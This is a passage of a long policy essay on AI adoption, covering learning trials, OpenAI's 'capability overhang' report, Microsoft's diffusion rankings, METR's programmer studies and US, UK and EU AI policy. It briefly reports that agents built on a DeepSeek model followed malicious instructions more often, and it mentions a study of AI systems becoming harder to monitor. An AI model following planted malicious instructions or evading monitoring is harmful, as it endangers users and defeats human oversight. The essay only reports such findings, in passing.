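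During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than those without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. Many pupils had asked the plain chatbot for the answer. They did not think they had learned less, so they could have rated the chatbot highly in a survey of perceived usefulness, the central measure in acceptance models.

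AI helped in other trials. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class. The 194 students took one lesson each way, on two different topics. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and instructed it to take students through one step at a time. They tested students straight after each lesson, so the study did not measure how much students remembered months later.

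Martín De Simone and colleagues reported in 2025 on a World Bank trial in Nigeria in which secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in after-school English sessions for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who did not attend, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons rather than the chatbot.

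In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a trial with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz right afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

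| Trial | AI tool | Test afterwards, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani, maths | Plain chatbot | 17% lower |
| Bastani, maths | Tutor with safeguards | About the same |
| Kestin, physics | Step-by-step tutor | More than twice the gain |
| De Simone, English | Chatbot with a teacher, in extra sessions | 0.23 standard deviations higher |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Coding assistant | 50% against 67% |

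The Dutch academics' statement that AI use has been shown to hinder learning is therefore true of some tools but not in general. The July letter's more cautious claim, that there was insufficient evidence of gains, was reasonable for ordinary chatbots but did not account for the specially designed tutors. A tool's effect on learning seems to depend on whether the student still has to do the thinking. If that is right, newer models may not remove the problem, because students are more tempted to copy from a chatbot that is right more often.

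The Nigerian pupils gained whatever their starting level, but girls and pupils who were already doing well gained most. This supports the reply that refusing AI could deprive poor schools of a cheap tutor, but the uneven gains suggest that a tutor could also widen the gap between strong and weak pupils in the same class.

The two sides also disagree about which score matters. Someone who expects graduates always to have AI can cite the 48% gain in practice, while a teacher who wants students to manage without it will cite the exam. These trials did not track students into jobs, so they cannot settle whether refusal leaves students unprepared. They also do not address the objections to piracy and labour conditions, which would stand even if the chatbot taught extremely well.

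### A study in which refusers could be right

A better study would first separate teachers' reasons for refusing. "I have no time to learn this" describes a teacher's circumstances, "the company stole my books" is an objection to the company, and "my students will stop thinking" is a prediction about the tool. Researchers could then test the predictions.

Suppose researchers ask 40 lecturers how using AI for a term would change students' scores on an exam taken without it. The 30 who use AI in their teaching predict an average rise of 6 points, and the 10 who refuse it predict an average fall of 4. Lecturers willing to teach with or without AI then let the researchers randomly assign their classes to a plain chatbot, an AI tutor with safeguards, or no AI.

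| Tool | Actual change | Adopters' error | Refusers' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | −5 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| Tutor with safeguards | +3 points | 3 points | 7 points |

The refusers understood the plain chatbot better than the adopters did, but they were wrong about the tutor. A questionnaire about barriers would have produced a high risk score for the 10 refusers in both cases and led to a recommendation of support or training for them. The results would instead suggest withdrawing the chatbot and showing the refusers the evidence on the tutor.

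The researchers would need to repeat the exam some months later, since any gain may fade, and add a second exam with AI allowed, for those who care most about preparing students for work. They should also report each subject separately, because AI might help in physics and do harm in a writing course, just as hybrid seed was profitable on some farms and not on others. An average across the university would hide these differences. Before the term begins, both groups of lecturers should write down what result would change their minds, though a lecturer who objects to piracy might reasonably write that no exam result would.

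## OpenAI's capability overhang and Microsoft's adoption rankings

A company's usage data can't distinguish a teacher who refuses generative AI on principle from one who has never heard of it, because neither uses the product. OpenAI and Microsoft both publish reports based on such data, and both treat low use as a problem that governments should help solve. OpenAI calls the problem a "capability overhang", a phrase that had been used as a warning three years earlier.

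### Clark's warning about GPT-4

Jack Clark worked at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote in his AI research newsletter that the model had a capability overhang (Clark, 2023, *Import AI 321*). He said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do and that users would find out over the coming years, so "we don't know the full extent of plausible misuses or harms".

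Researchers had already found an example in 2022, when Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave arithmetic word problems to a model from the GPT-3 family, which preceded GPT-4. The model solved 17.7% of the problems, and 78.7% when they added "Let's think step by step" to each question. It already had the ability, but someone had to find the phrase that brought it out, and a phrase that brought out an ability to commit fraud would have been just as hard to foresee.

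Clark was arguing that nobody could yet vouch for GPT-4, not that companies should keep such models to themselves. A month earlier, in a remark about a music generator, he had complained that the future was "locked up in a datacenter". The programmer Simon Willison saved the remark on his blog.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what people typically do with them. It treats the abilities as known and attributes the gap to users. This overhang shrinks when people use the model more, whereas Clark's shrinks when someone discovers what a model can do, and that discovery may be a reason to restrict the model. Taken literally, OpenAI's definition also covers abilities that nobody should use, such as a chatbot's ability to write convincing scam letters.

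OpenAI measured the gap by counting "reasoning tokens", the words and pieces of words that its models produce while working through a hard question, before they answer. It called the total "thinking capabilities". It included only subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, so that everyone had the same tools, and compared the median subscriber's use with that of the subscriber at the 95th percentile.

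| Comparison | Reasoning tokens per user | Per message |
|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile subscriber against the median | 7 times | Almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee against the typical subscriber | 15 times | More than 5 times |
| "Leading" countries against "lagging" ones | 3 times | Not given |

The ratio of seven measures how unequally people use ChatGPT. It would not change if every subscriber doubled their use. If the heaviest users halved theirs, it would fall to 3.5, and the overhang would appear to shrink even though nobody was getting more out of the tool. If OpenAI released a model twice as capable and people's use stayed the same, the overhang would grow under OpenAI's definition, but the ratio would still be seven. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the upper limit of what the tools can do.

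Reasoning tokens also measure how much the model reasons, not what the user gets from it. A pupil who pastes in maths homework makes the model reason at length, and so counts as a deeper user than one who asks it to check an essay's spelling. In the Turkish trial, pupils who could ask a plain chatbot for answers did worse in the exam than those with only their notes. A newer model that needed fewer tokens to reach the same answer would make everyone's use look shallower.

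The comparison with OpenAI's own staff is weaker still, because many of them write software or do research, and their job is to improve the product. OpenAI regards the figure of 15 as an underestimate because it leaves out Codex, the company's coding tool. That may be true, but a higher figure for OpenAI's staff would not show how much reasoning a shopkeeper could use.

### "Leading" and "lagging" countries

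OpenAI compared more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users by the average number of reasoning tokens per Plus subscriber. In several places it describes this as use "per person", as did George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, when he announced the findings. But a country's subscribers can be very unlike the rest of its people. The average was highest in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. OpenAI explains in its note on methods that the $20 subscription takes a bigger share of income there, so the people who pay for it are probably keener than the average resident.

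Two invented countries show how far this can mislead. Each has 1,000 adults, and ordinary use is measured in units of reasoning tokens:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Plus subscribers | 100 | 5 |
| Units per subscriber | 10 | 30 |
| Total units | 1,000 | 150 |
| Units per adult | 1 | 0.15 |

Country B leads by three to one on OpenAI's measure. Per adult, it uses less than a sixth as much as country A.

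OpenAI says the differences between countries "could reflect many factors". It lists internet connections and other infrastructure, device ownership, affordability, how well the tools handle local languages, schooling, digital skills, industry mix, and access to related tools and training. OpenAI does not blame people for being backward, which is an improvement on much of the older diffusion research. But the list omits people who considered the tool and decided to use it little or not at all, and countries whose schools or courts deliberately restrict it. The usage data could not have revealed these cases, because they record what subscribers did but not why, and they leave out everyone who never subscribed.

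Elsewhere OpenAI attributes the overhang to a lack of "agency" as well as access, and defines agency as the ability and incentive to use AI meaningfully at work. A lack of incentive could describe someone for whom the tool isn't worth the trouble. By this definition, a lecturer who considers a chatbot and decides against it has too little agency, although in ordinary English her decision shows plenty of it.

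OpenAI's figures on companies reflect the same assumption. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise every month, 19% have never used its data analysis, 14% its reasoning and 12% its search, and OpenAI writes that many have "not yet engaged" with these tools. Some of these users may need training, but others may have no data to analyse.

Rogers would have called OpenAI a change agency. The report ends with OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme offering governments training, school projects and data centres, and lists eleven countries that have signed up. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) went further than the research, warning that some countries risk "falling behind in ways that will be difficult to reverse", but neither he nor the report gives evidence about how hard it is to catch up. The available evidence comes from Microsoft and suggests that a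 country can catch up quickly.

### Microsoft's league table

Microsoft regularly reports what it calls AI diffusion, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company estimates this share from telemetry, the usage data its software sends back, and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. These adjustments presumably matter most where few people own a Windows computer. Microsoft acknowledges that no single metric is perfect but considers this one the strongest available for comparing countries.

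Someone who asked a chatbot one question between January and March counts the same as someone who used it all day. The definition also helps explain why the U.S. figure, 31.3%, is so far below Pew's finding that about half of American adults had used chatbots, since Pew asked whether people had ever used one.

The first-quarter edition ranks the United Arab Emirates first at 70.1%, followed by Singapore at 63.4% and Norway at 48.6%. Microsoft wrote that the United States had "finally started to move up", from 24th to 21st. In the next quarter, American use rose by 1.7 percentage points and world use by 1 point, but the country stayed 21st. The trade publication MediaPost covered this in *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the Emirates, *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reported the same edition as a victory. Denmark had dropped two places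 in the first quarter even though its use rose by 2.5 points. A ranking can make faster adoption look like failure because it shows only a country's position relative to others.

### A widening divide

Microsoft's main worry is the gap between richer countries (the "Global North") and poorer ones (the "Global South"). Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to take part in the AI economy. The company subtitled Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* "A widening digital divide". The figures for the second quarter of 2026, the latest edition, come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report:

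| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has widened in every edition, while the ratio has barely changed. Use grew by roughly a quarter in both groups over the year, so Microsoft's statement that adoption in the North grew "more than twice as fast" is true only if growth is measured in percentage points.

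The adoption gap between two countries can widen even if both follow the same S-curve. Suppose both curves have a slope of 0.5 per year and a ceiling of 100%, but one country starts two years later. When the leader is at 12%, the follower is at 5%. When the leader reaches 50%, the follower is at 27%, and when the leader reaches 88%, the follower is at 73%. The gap grows from 7 points to 23, then shrinks to 15. The South may not follow the North's curve, since its ceiling may be lower, but a widening gap at this stage is not enough to tell whether it will.

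Microsoft attributes the divide to unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and a lack of digital skills. Its own figures partly support this. About 90% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Among those with access, about 31% use AI in the North and 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its connected people used AI at the same rate as now, the gap would fall from 12 points to about 6, so access could account for roughly half of it. Microsoft also uses internet access to convert its telemetry into national shares, so some of the link between access and AI use probably comes from the method.

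Calling low adoption a divide is fair for a village without electricity, because people there have not rejected anything. The term works less well among rich countries. Microsoft puts adoption at 48.6% in Norway and 31.2% in Denmark, and poor infrastructure cannot explain a 17-point gap between these neighbours. Microsoft does not explain it. Danes may have tighter rules at work, different jobs or more doubts, or Microsoft's adjustments may suit one country better than the other. In a podcast on the report, the company's president, Brad Smith, did mention the role of trust in adoption, along with "troubling divides".

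The most useful part of Microsoft's report links growth in Asia to models that work better in Asian languages. South Korea's adoption rate rose from 30.7% to 37.1% in one edition. On one standard knowledge test, GPT-3.5 answered 70% of questions correctly in English in 2023 but only 50% in Japanese. By 2024, GPT-4o answered 80% correctly in Japanese. A Japanese worker who tried a chatbot in 2023 and went back to her dictionary had judged it correctly. Southern farmers had been in the same position with hybrid maize until breeders produced seed for their region. A Korean or Japanese government that interpreted low use in 2023 as reluctance might have paid for a campaign to promote AI when people were waiting for a better product.

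### Employees who resist

In October 2026, the consulting firm Gartner told a conference in London that 47% of employees who are expected to use AI at work are actively resisting it. Blake (2026), in *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail*, reports that Gartner surveyed 11,838 workers in 40 countries and gave fear of losing jobs as the main cause. Gartner calls this a "workforce identity crisis", but an employee who expects AI to replace her has a practical reason to resist that has little to do with identity.

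Blake does not define active resistance, so the 47% could include both people who refuse on principle and people who complain in meetings. The headline also links resistance to failed investments, but the article attributes up to 84% of failed AI projects to leadership and organisation.

Gartner (2025) also contradicted the headline. It announced in December 2025 that executives often wrongly blame staff resistance when AI adds little value. It found that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work. In its survey of 2,986 employees, 37% did not use AI although they could, because their colleagues were not using it, which is the social influence that UTAUT describes. Gartner blamed executives for introducing the tools too quickly.

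The two surveys may both be right, since a person can be excited about AI and still resist the version an employer imposes. But a manager who reads only the later survey will look for ways to change the staff instead of examining the rollout, as the earlier survey would lead them to do. In May 2026 Gartner (2026) added that most leaders mistake figures on access or adoption for real change. ITPro's *Upskill your staff in AI or expect them to quit, says Gartner* reports that 19% of employees in the same research said AI had saved them no time.

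Blake also counts caution inside companies as an obstacle. The article complains that organisations demand near-perfect accuracy before they use an AI tool, and that security reviews can take 11 weeks when a user needs only minutes to start, but it does not report what the reviews found.

### Does more use bring more benefit?

OpenAI's case for closing the overhang depends on people gaining more as they use more of what AI can do. Its evidence is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used the advanced features reported saving more time. OpenAI calls this a "measurable productivity impact", and Osborne wrote that deeper use already brings "real productivity gains". But the survey measured workers' impressions, and those who expected a tool to help may have been more likely to explore its features.

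In 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, checked such impressions by timing programmers at work. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, each taking about two hours. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's early-2025 models.

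| | Change in time with AI | A two-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 19% more | 143 minutes |

The 16 programmers believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but they were slower with it. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its exact size is uncertain, though even the lower end contradicts their estimate. Most of them kept using Cursor afterwards. They may have enjoyed it or found the work less tiring, which are real benefits. But a survey would have recorded satisfied users and time savings, and missed the slowdown.

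Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI relies on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months, but it does not mention METR's trial.

The trial covered people who knew their own code extremely well, and its tools are long out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but both margins of error included no change. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because participants' choices had begun to skew the experiment. Some programmers would not take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part left out tasks they did not want to do without it. The tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing from the experiment.

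These refusals are evidence that the tools had improved, though the first trial showed that a programmer's enthusiasm is weak evidence by itself. According to Microsoft, programmers sent 78% more batches of code to GitHub, a site where they store and share it, in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. The monthly number of changes that projects accepted from AI agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Each of those changes had at least been approved for its project, but the totals don't measure whether the code was useful, and more code means more to maintain.

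The Swedish breast-screening trial is better evidence of measured gains outside programming than any of the industry reports. AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% without missing more cancers, though only in one task, where researchers could check the system's output against what happened to the women. Gains are much harder to find in profits. Blake cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 80% of people said AI had made them more productive, while only 37% of organisations credited it with any profit, about the same as the year before. Some of the reported productivity gain may be illusory, as in METR's first trial, and some may be real time savings that companies have not learned to use. In March, Gartner (2026) reported that 45% of managers thought AI had improved their team's work as much as they had expected.

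The overhang is probably real for some users and some tasks, and large for programmers who still avoid agents because of a bad experience in 2024. The sevenfold ratio doesn't show which users these are. A company could find out by randomly assigning its own tasks to be done with or without AI, as METR did, and checking the quality of the results.

### Slow diffusion as a safety margin

Even where AI clearly helps, a slow spread may be useful. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known version of this argument. It distinguishes between inventing a capability, turning it into products, people first using those products, and the much slower process of reorganising work around them. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings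 and the jobs. AI models can therefore improve quickly while their effects on society take many years to arrive.

The two researchers cite a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Microsoft's measure would reflect the share of people who had used AI but not the share of working hours it assisted.

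Narayanan and Kapoor think this slow pace is reassuring, especially where mistakes can kill. Hospitals, courts and power companies decide how much authority to give an AI system, and can extend it as they learn where the system fails. As an example of what goes wrong otherwise, they cite a tool that warned hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in one hospital system. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies to help AI spread, such as training. But they treat an institution's slowness as part of how society controls a technology, whereas in an adoption report it appears only as a delay.

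The 11-week security review may therefore be worth its cost. Suppose an AI tool would save 200 employees an hour a week each, at $50 an hour. The review costs the company $110,000 in lost time, so it pays for itself if it has more than a 5.5% chance of preventing a $2 million data leak. If the tool turns out to slow people down, as Cursor did in 2025, the delay costs nothing. If the tool would save each employee a day a week, the review would need about a 44% chance of preventing the leak, and the company ought to find a quicker way to do it.

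This slowness is not reliable, even in medicine, which is supposed to be a slow, careful field. Most American breast clinics adopted computer-aided detection within a decade, largely because insurers paid for it and it came with the mammography machines.

The other reply comes from people who worry about sudden change. If models keep improving while few people use what they can do, unused abilities accumulate, and a better interface, a lower price or support for another language may bring them into wide use all at once. South Korea gained 6.4 points in a single edition of Microsoft's ranking, and the agents' accepted changes on GitHub multiplied by 28 in ten months. Iowa farmers had to buy new seed each spring, so adoption took at least one decision a year, whereas a chatbot's maker can upgrade it overnight for hundreds of millions of people without any of them choosing the new version. On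 this view, it is safer for people to meet each new ability early, while the problems are still small, which is also an argument for gradual release.

Both arguments can be right about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns organisations that have to change their habits, insurance and staffing before they can hand over a decision to AI, and a better chatbot doesn't remove those obstacles. The reply applies best to uses that need no organisation, such as writing essays or code, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports it there. Clark's kind of overhang also strengthens the reply, because regulators cannot have prepared for an ability that nobody has found. Wider use would help people find such abilities, but whoever finds one might not report it.

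Misuse complicates the idea of a safety margin, because one organization's caution doesn't slow the people misusing AI. While a hospital spends 11 weeks reviewing an AI tool, a criminal can use a similar model to look for holes in the hospital's software. A shorter review makes the hospital safer if the tool finds and repairs such holes, but 11 weeks may not be long enough for a tool that recommends treatments.

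## Adoption as a goal of AI policy

OpenAI and Microsoft want governments to help increase the use of AI, and by the end of 2025 the United States, Britain and the European Union all had plans to do so. These governments also regulate AI, buy it for hospitals and armies, and answer to the people it harms. Their plans help decide where public money goes, so it matters how governments explain in them why some people are reluctant to use AI.

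### The American plan

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, describes AI as a race for global dominance that the United States has to win. Its chapter on adoption identifies the "bottleneck" as now being "the limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations, rather than a shortage of models or tools. The chapter calls health care especially slow and lists three causes: "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. As a remedy, the plan proposes a "try-first" culture across American industry.

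The first cause combines lack of understanding with distrust, which are different things. A clinic manager who has never seen an AI tool may lack understanding, while a doctor whose hospital relied on the faulty sepsis warning tool distrusts AI because she understands that product well. The plan's own chapter on research gives grounds for her distrust, stating that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output and that this makes advanced AI hard to use "where lives are at stake". It therefore recommends a research programme on understanding and controlling AI, led by the Defense Department's research agency. In the trade press, Becker's Hospital Review's *White House unveils AI strategy with healthcare focus* mentions only the distrust, giving the reason as "mistrust of automation".

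The other two causes the plan gives lie in the system rather than with doctors. To address them, it proposes places where hospitals and companies can test AI quickly with a regulator's agreement, provided they share their data and results. It also proposes national standards for fields such as health care and farming. Both ideas are good. American clinics used early breast-screening software for years before anyone published results from ordinary practice, and a duty to share data might have shortened that time. But the plan also asks officials to measure "how much AI increases productivity" at realistic tasks, which assumes an increase. METR's first trial with programmers found a decrease, so studies should be designed to detect either result.

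The chapter on the armed forces goes further, with a recommendation that once the Defense Department has successfully automated a piece of work, it should "strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. This discourages discontinuance in advance, because an officer who later found that the AI version was worse would have to argue against the policy as well as the software.

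### Britain and the European Union

Britain's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and proposed no new AI law for the time being. "Pro-innovation" here described light regulation, whereas Rogers used the term for the idea that everybody should adopt a product.

The UK government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). He recommended that ministers "push hard on cross-economy AI adoption" and "be on the side of innovators" in every part of the plan. His main argument was that investing and preparing too little would be much more dangerous than doing too much.

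This argument is persuasive for computers and training, since a country with a spare data centre has lost some money and can sell the capacity. Clifford also expected AI to keep improving quickly and to start carrying out long tasks by itself, and it has. The argument is weaker for adoption. If a welfare office adopts a faulty system for deciding claims, the harm falls on claimants, who are left out of the plan's comparison of the two risks.

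The plan's recommendation for regulators has a similar gap. Each regulator would report every year on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth, using measures such as how long it took to publish guidance and decide on licences. A quick refusal would score as well as a quick approval on licensing time, but none of the listed measures records the harm that a refusal prevented. If regulators still did too little for innovation, Clifford suggested that ministers consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products and override a sector's rules. That body would take on the liability.

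For the public sector, Clifford recommended "Scan > Pilot > Scale", in which officials would look for promising uses, run small trials, publish "robust evaluation", and extend the trials that succeed. A pilot that goes badly need not grow, but the detailed recommendations for the last stage cover only how to expand, not how to withdraw a tool that did well in the pilot and badly afterwards. In January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. That figure measures how much officials have done and does not show whether patients or taxpayers are better off.

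The European Union's Digital Decade programme, adopted in 2022, aims for at least 75% of European businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, in line with their business needs. A business could meet this target by using cloud computing without any AI, but the European Commission has compared the use of AI alone with the 75% figure when monitoring progress. About 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025.

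Setting the target means deciding the right level of adoption in advance. Nobody has shown whether AI would be profitable for three-quarters of European firms or only half, and the answer will change as AI improves.

In October 2025 the European Commission added the *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), which aims to reach more firms in about ten fields, from health care to farming. It encourages companies to embrace AI "while considering the risks through an AI First Policy". This policy is milder than its name suggests, since the Commission wants organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make an important decision, and to weigh its benefits and risks. A firm that considered AI and rejected it every time would be following the policy, but it would be hard to say that the firm was following "try-first".

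### The governments' case

The three governments have better reasons for promoting AI than the sponsors of early diffusion research usually had, starting with economic growth. Clifford's plan reports that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, and that assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time on repetitive work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a large US Census Bureau survey and found that businesses using AI in more of their work tended to perform better commercially. This is a correlation, and may simply reflect that successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

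The second reason to promote adoption is to improve public services. England has too few radiologists for its scans, and a £21 million fund has helped 66 hospital trusts buy AI that checks chest images for lung cancer. If this software helps with chest scans as much as the Swedish trial suggests AI can help with breast screening, patients will wait less. But buying the software doesn't show that it helps, as was also true of Medicare's payments for early breast-screening software, so the fund also needs to pay for following patients after their scans.

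The third reason is security, which is the hardest to weigh against any one user's caution. The White House wants regular assessments of how much AI American defence and intelligence agencies use compared with their rivals. If a hostile army can plan faster with AI, an army without it may lose, even if it had good reasons to wait. Clifford makes a similar argument about peaceful competition, that countries that build and use AI will influence the values and safety of the systems everyone else ends up with. Both arguments are much stronger for some uses than for others, and an army's need for AI in intelligence work is not a reason for a primary school to adopt it quickly.

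These reasons support adoption only where AI does some good. Growth figures, hospital waiting times and crash records would reflect what ministers say they want more closely than an adoption rate does.

### Safety as an obstacle and safety as a selling point

In February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (CyberScoop, 2025). He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025) and argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025).

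Vance had more of an argument than the famous phrase suggests. He said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", and warned that large companies may ask for safety rules because small rivals cannot afford to follow them. That does happen, and it is a reason to ask who wrote a rule. But calling worry "hand-wringing" treats it as a habit of the worrier without addressing whether it is correct.

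The British plan presents safety as a way to help adoption. Clifford wrote that good regulation and testing can "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption". He recommended government support for AI assurance, which checks whether a system works as its maker claims, "to increase trust and adoption". In the 2023 white paper, the government made the same argument, that unless it dealt with the risks, people would lose trust and AI would spread more slowly.

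Safety measures often do increase adoption. Passengers fly partly because authorities investigate crashes. This argument gives ministers who care mainly about growth a reason to pay for testing, which Vance's framing does not. But it treats safety as useful only when it raises adoption, and accurate testing sometimes lowers adoption. Suppose an assurance firm tests the ten AI tools a hospital group uses, and the group drops the three that fail. Its patients are better off, but it now uses 30% fewer AI tools. A minister who paid for the tests to raise adoption would have to report a setback.

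Trust in an AI tool also has to match how well the tool works. Someone deciding whether to buy one needs to know how often it fails and for which people, and may reasonably trust it less after finding out.

The American plan also treats safety in a third way, as a matter of national defence. It warns that the most powerful models may soon pose new risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. It directs the government to test for these risks in partnership with developers and to prepare for AI failures in essential services. These measures do not depend on whether testing raises or lowers adoption. The plan therefore does address safety, but it pays more attention to an enemy's misuse of AI than to mistakes by software in, for example, an American hospital.

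### When the answer is no

Framing safety as either an obstacle to adoption or a route to it leaves little room for the finding that an organisation should not use a particular system. Such a finding counts as a delay under the first framing and a failure to adopt under the second. Officials do reach such findings, but mostly under other laws and documents.

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, software that infers the emotions of employees and pupils. The bans have applied since February 2025. They cover even companies that would gain from such software, so the law does not depend on each buyer's caution. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose whom to hire, were due to follow in August 2026. Parliament and the member states voted in June to postpone them, according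 to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

American agencies also have a rule for when to stop using AI. A spring 2025 White House budget office memorandum on federal use of AI directs them to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's benefits or medical care, and to stop using any that does not meet minimum safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing. The Action Plan praises the memorandum for removing onerous requirements but gives little sign that it contains this rule.

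The White House is most willing to consider rejecting an AI system when the system is Chinese. Its plan calls for officials to look for hidden weaknesses and "malicious behavior" in rivals' systems, and to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 the government's testers reported that software agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test was reasonable, and a hospital choosing between two American products could use a similar one.

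### New names for institutes and summits

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025.

In February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A month earlier, Clifford had praised the institute in his plan and recommended that it continue to grow.

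The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the renamed center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". He said that censorship and regulation had been used under the guise of national security, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The institutes' work changed less than their names. The British institute still tests the most powerful models before and after release. Its late-2026 publications include *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a subject well within what people meant by AI safety in 2023. The American centre still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and the Action Plan gave it more work, including the comparisons with Chinese models. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work, and the White House told the standards agency that houses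 the American centre to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. An employer who wants to know whether a recruitment tool treats women fairly therefore has less official help than before, although neither institute was set up to give that kind of help. Both concentrate on a few powerful models, not the thousands of products built from them.

The international summits lost the word sooner:

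| Date | Place | Name |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit |

The French organisers wanted to discuss jobs, the environment and AI that serves the public, as well as safety. India wanted attention to what AI could do for poorer countries, which had little say at Bletchley Park. Those are fair subjects for a summit, and the Indian government might reasonably see the original agenda as reflecting the worries of countries that already had the technology.

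Governments at Bletchley Park signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model if they could not stay within those limits. The later Paris statement contains nothing as specific as that promise. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris text. Britain objected that it included too little about national security and about how governments would oversee AI in practice.

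### American policy since the plan

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Action Plan had already recommended steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, while respecting "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

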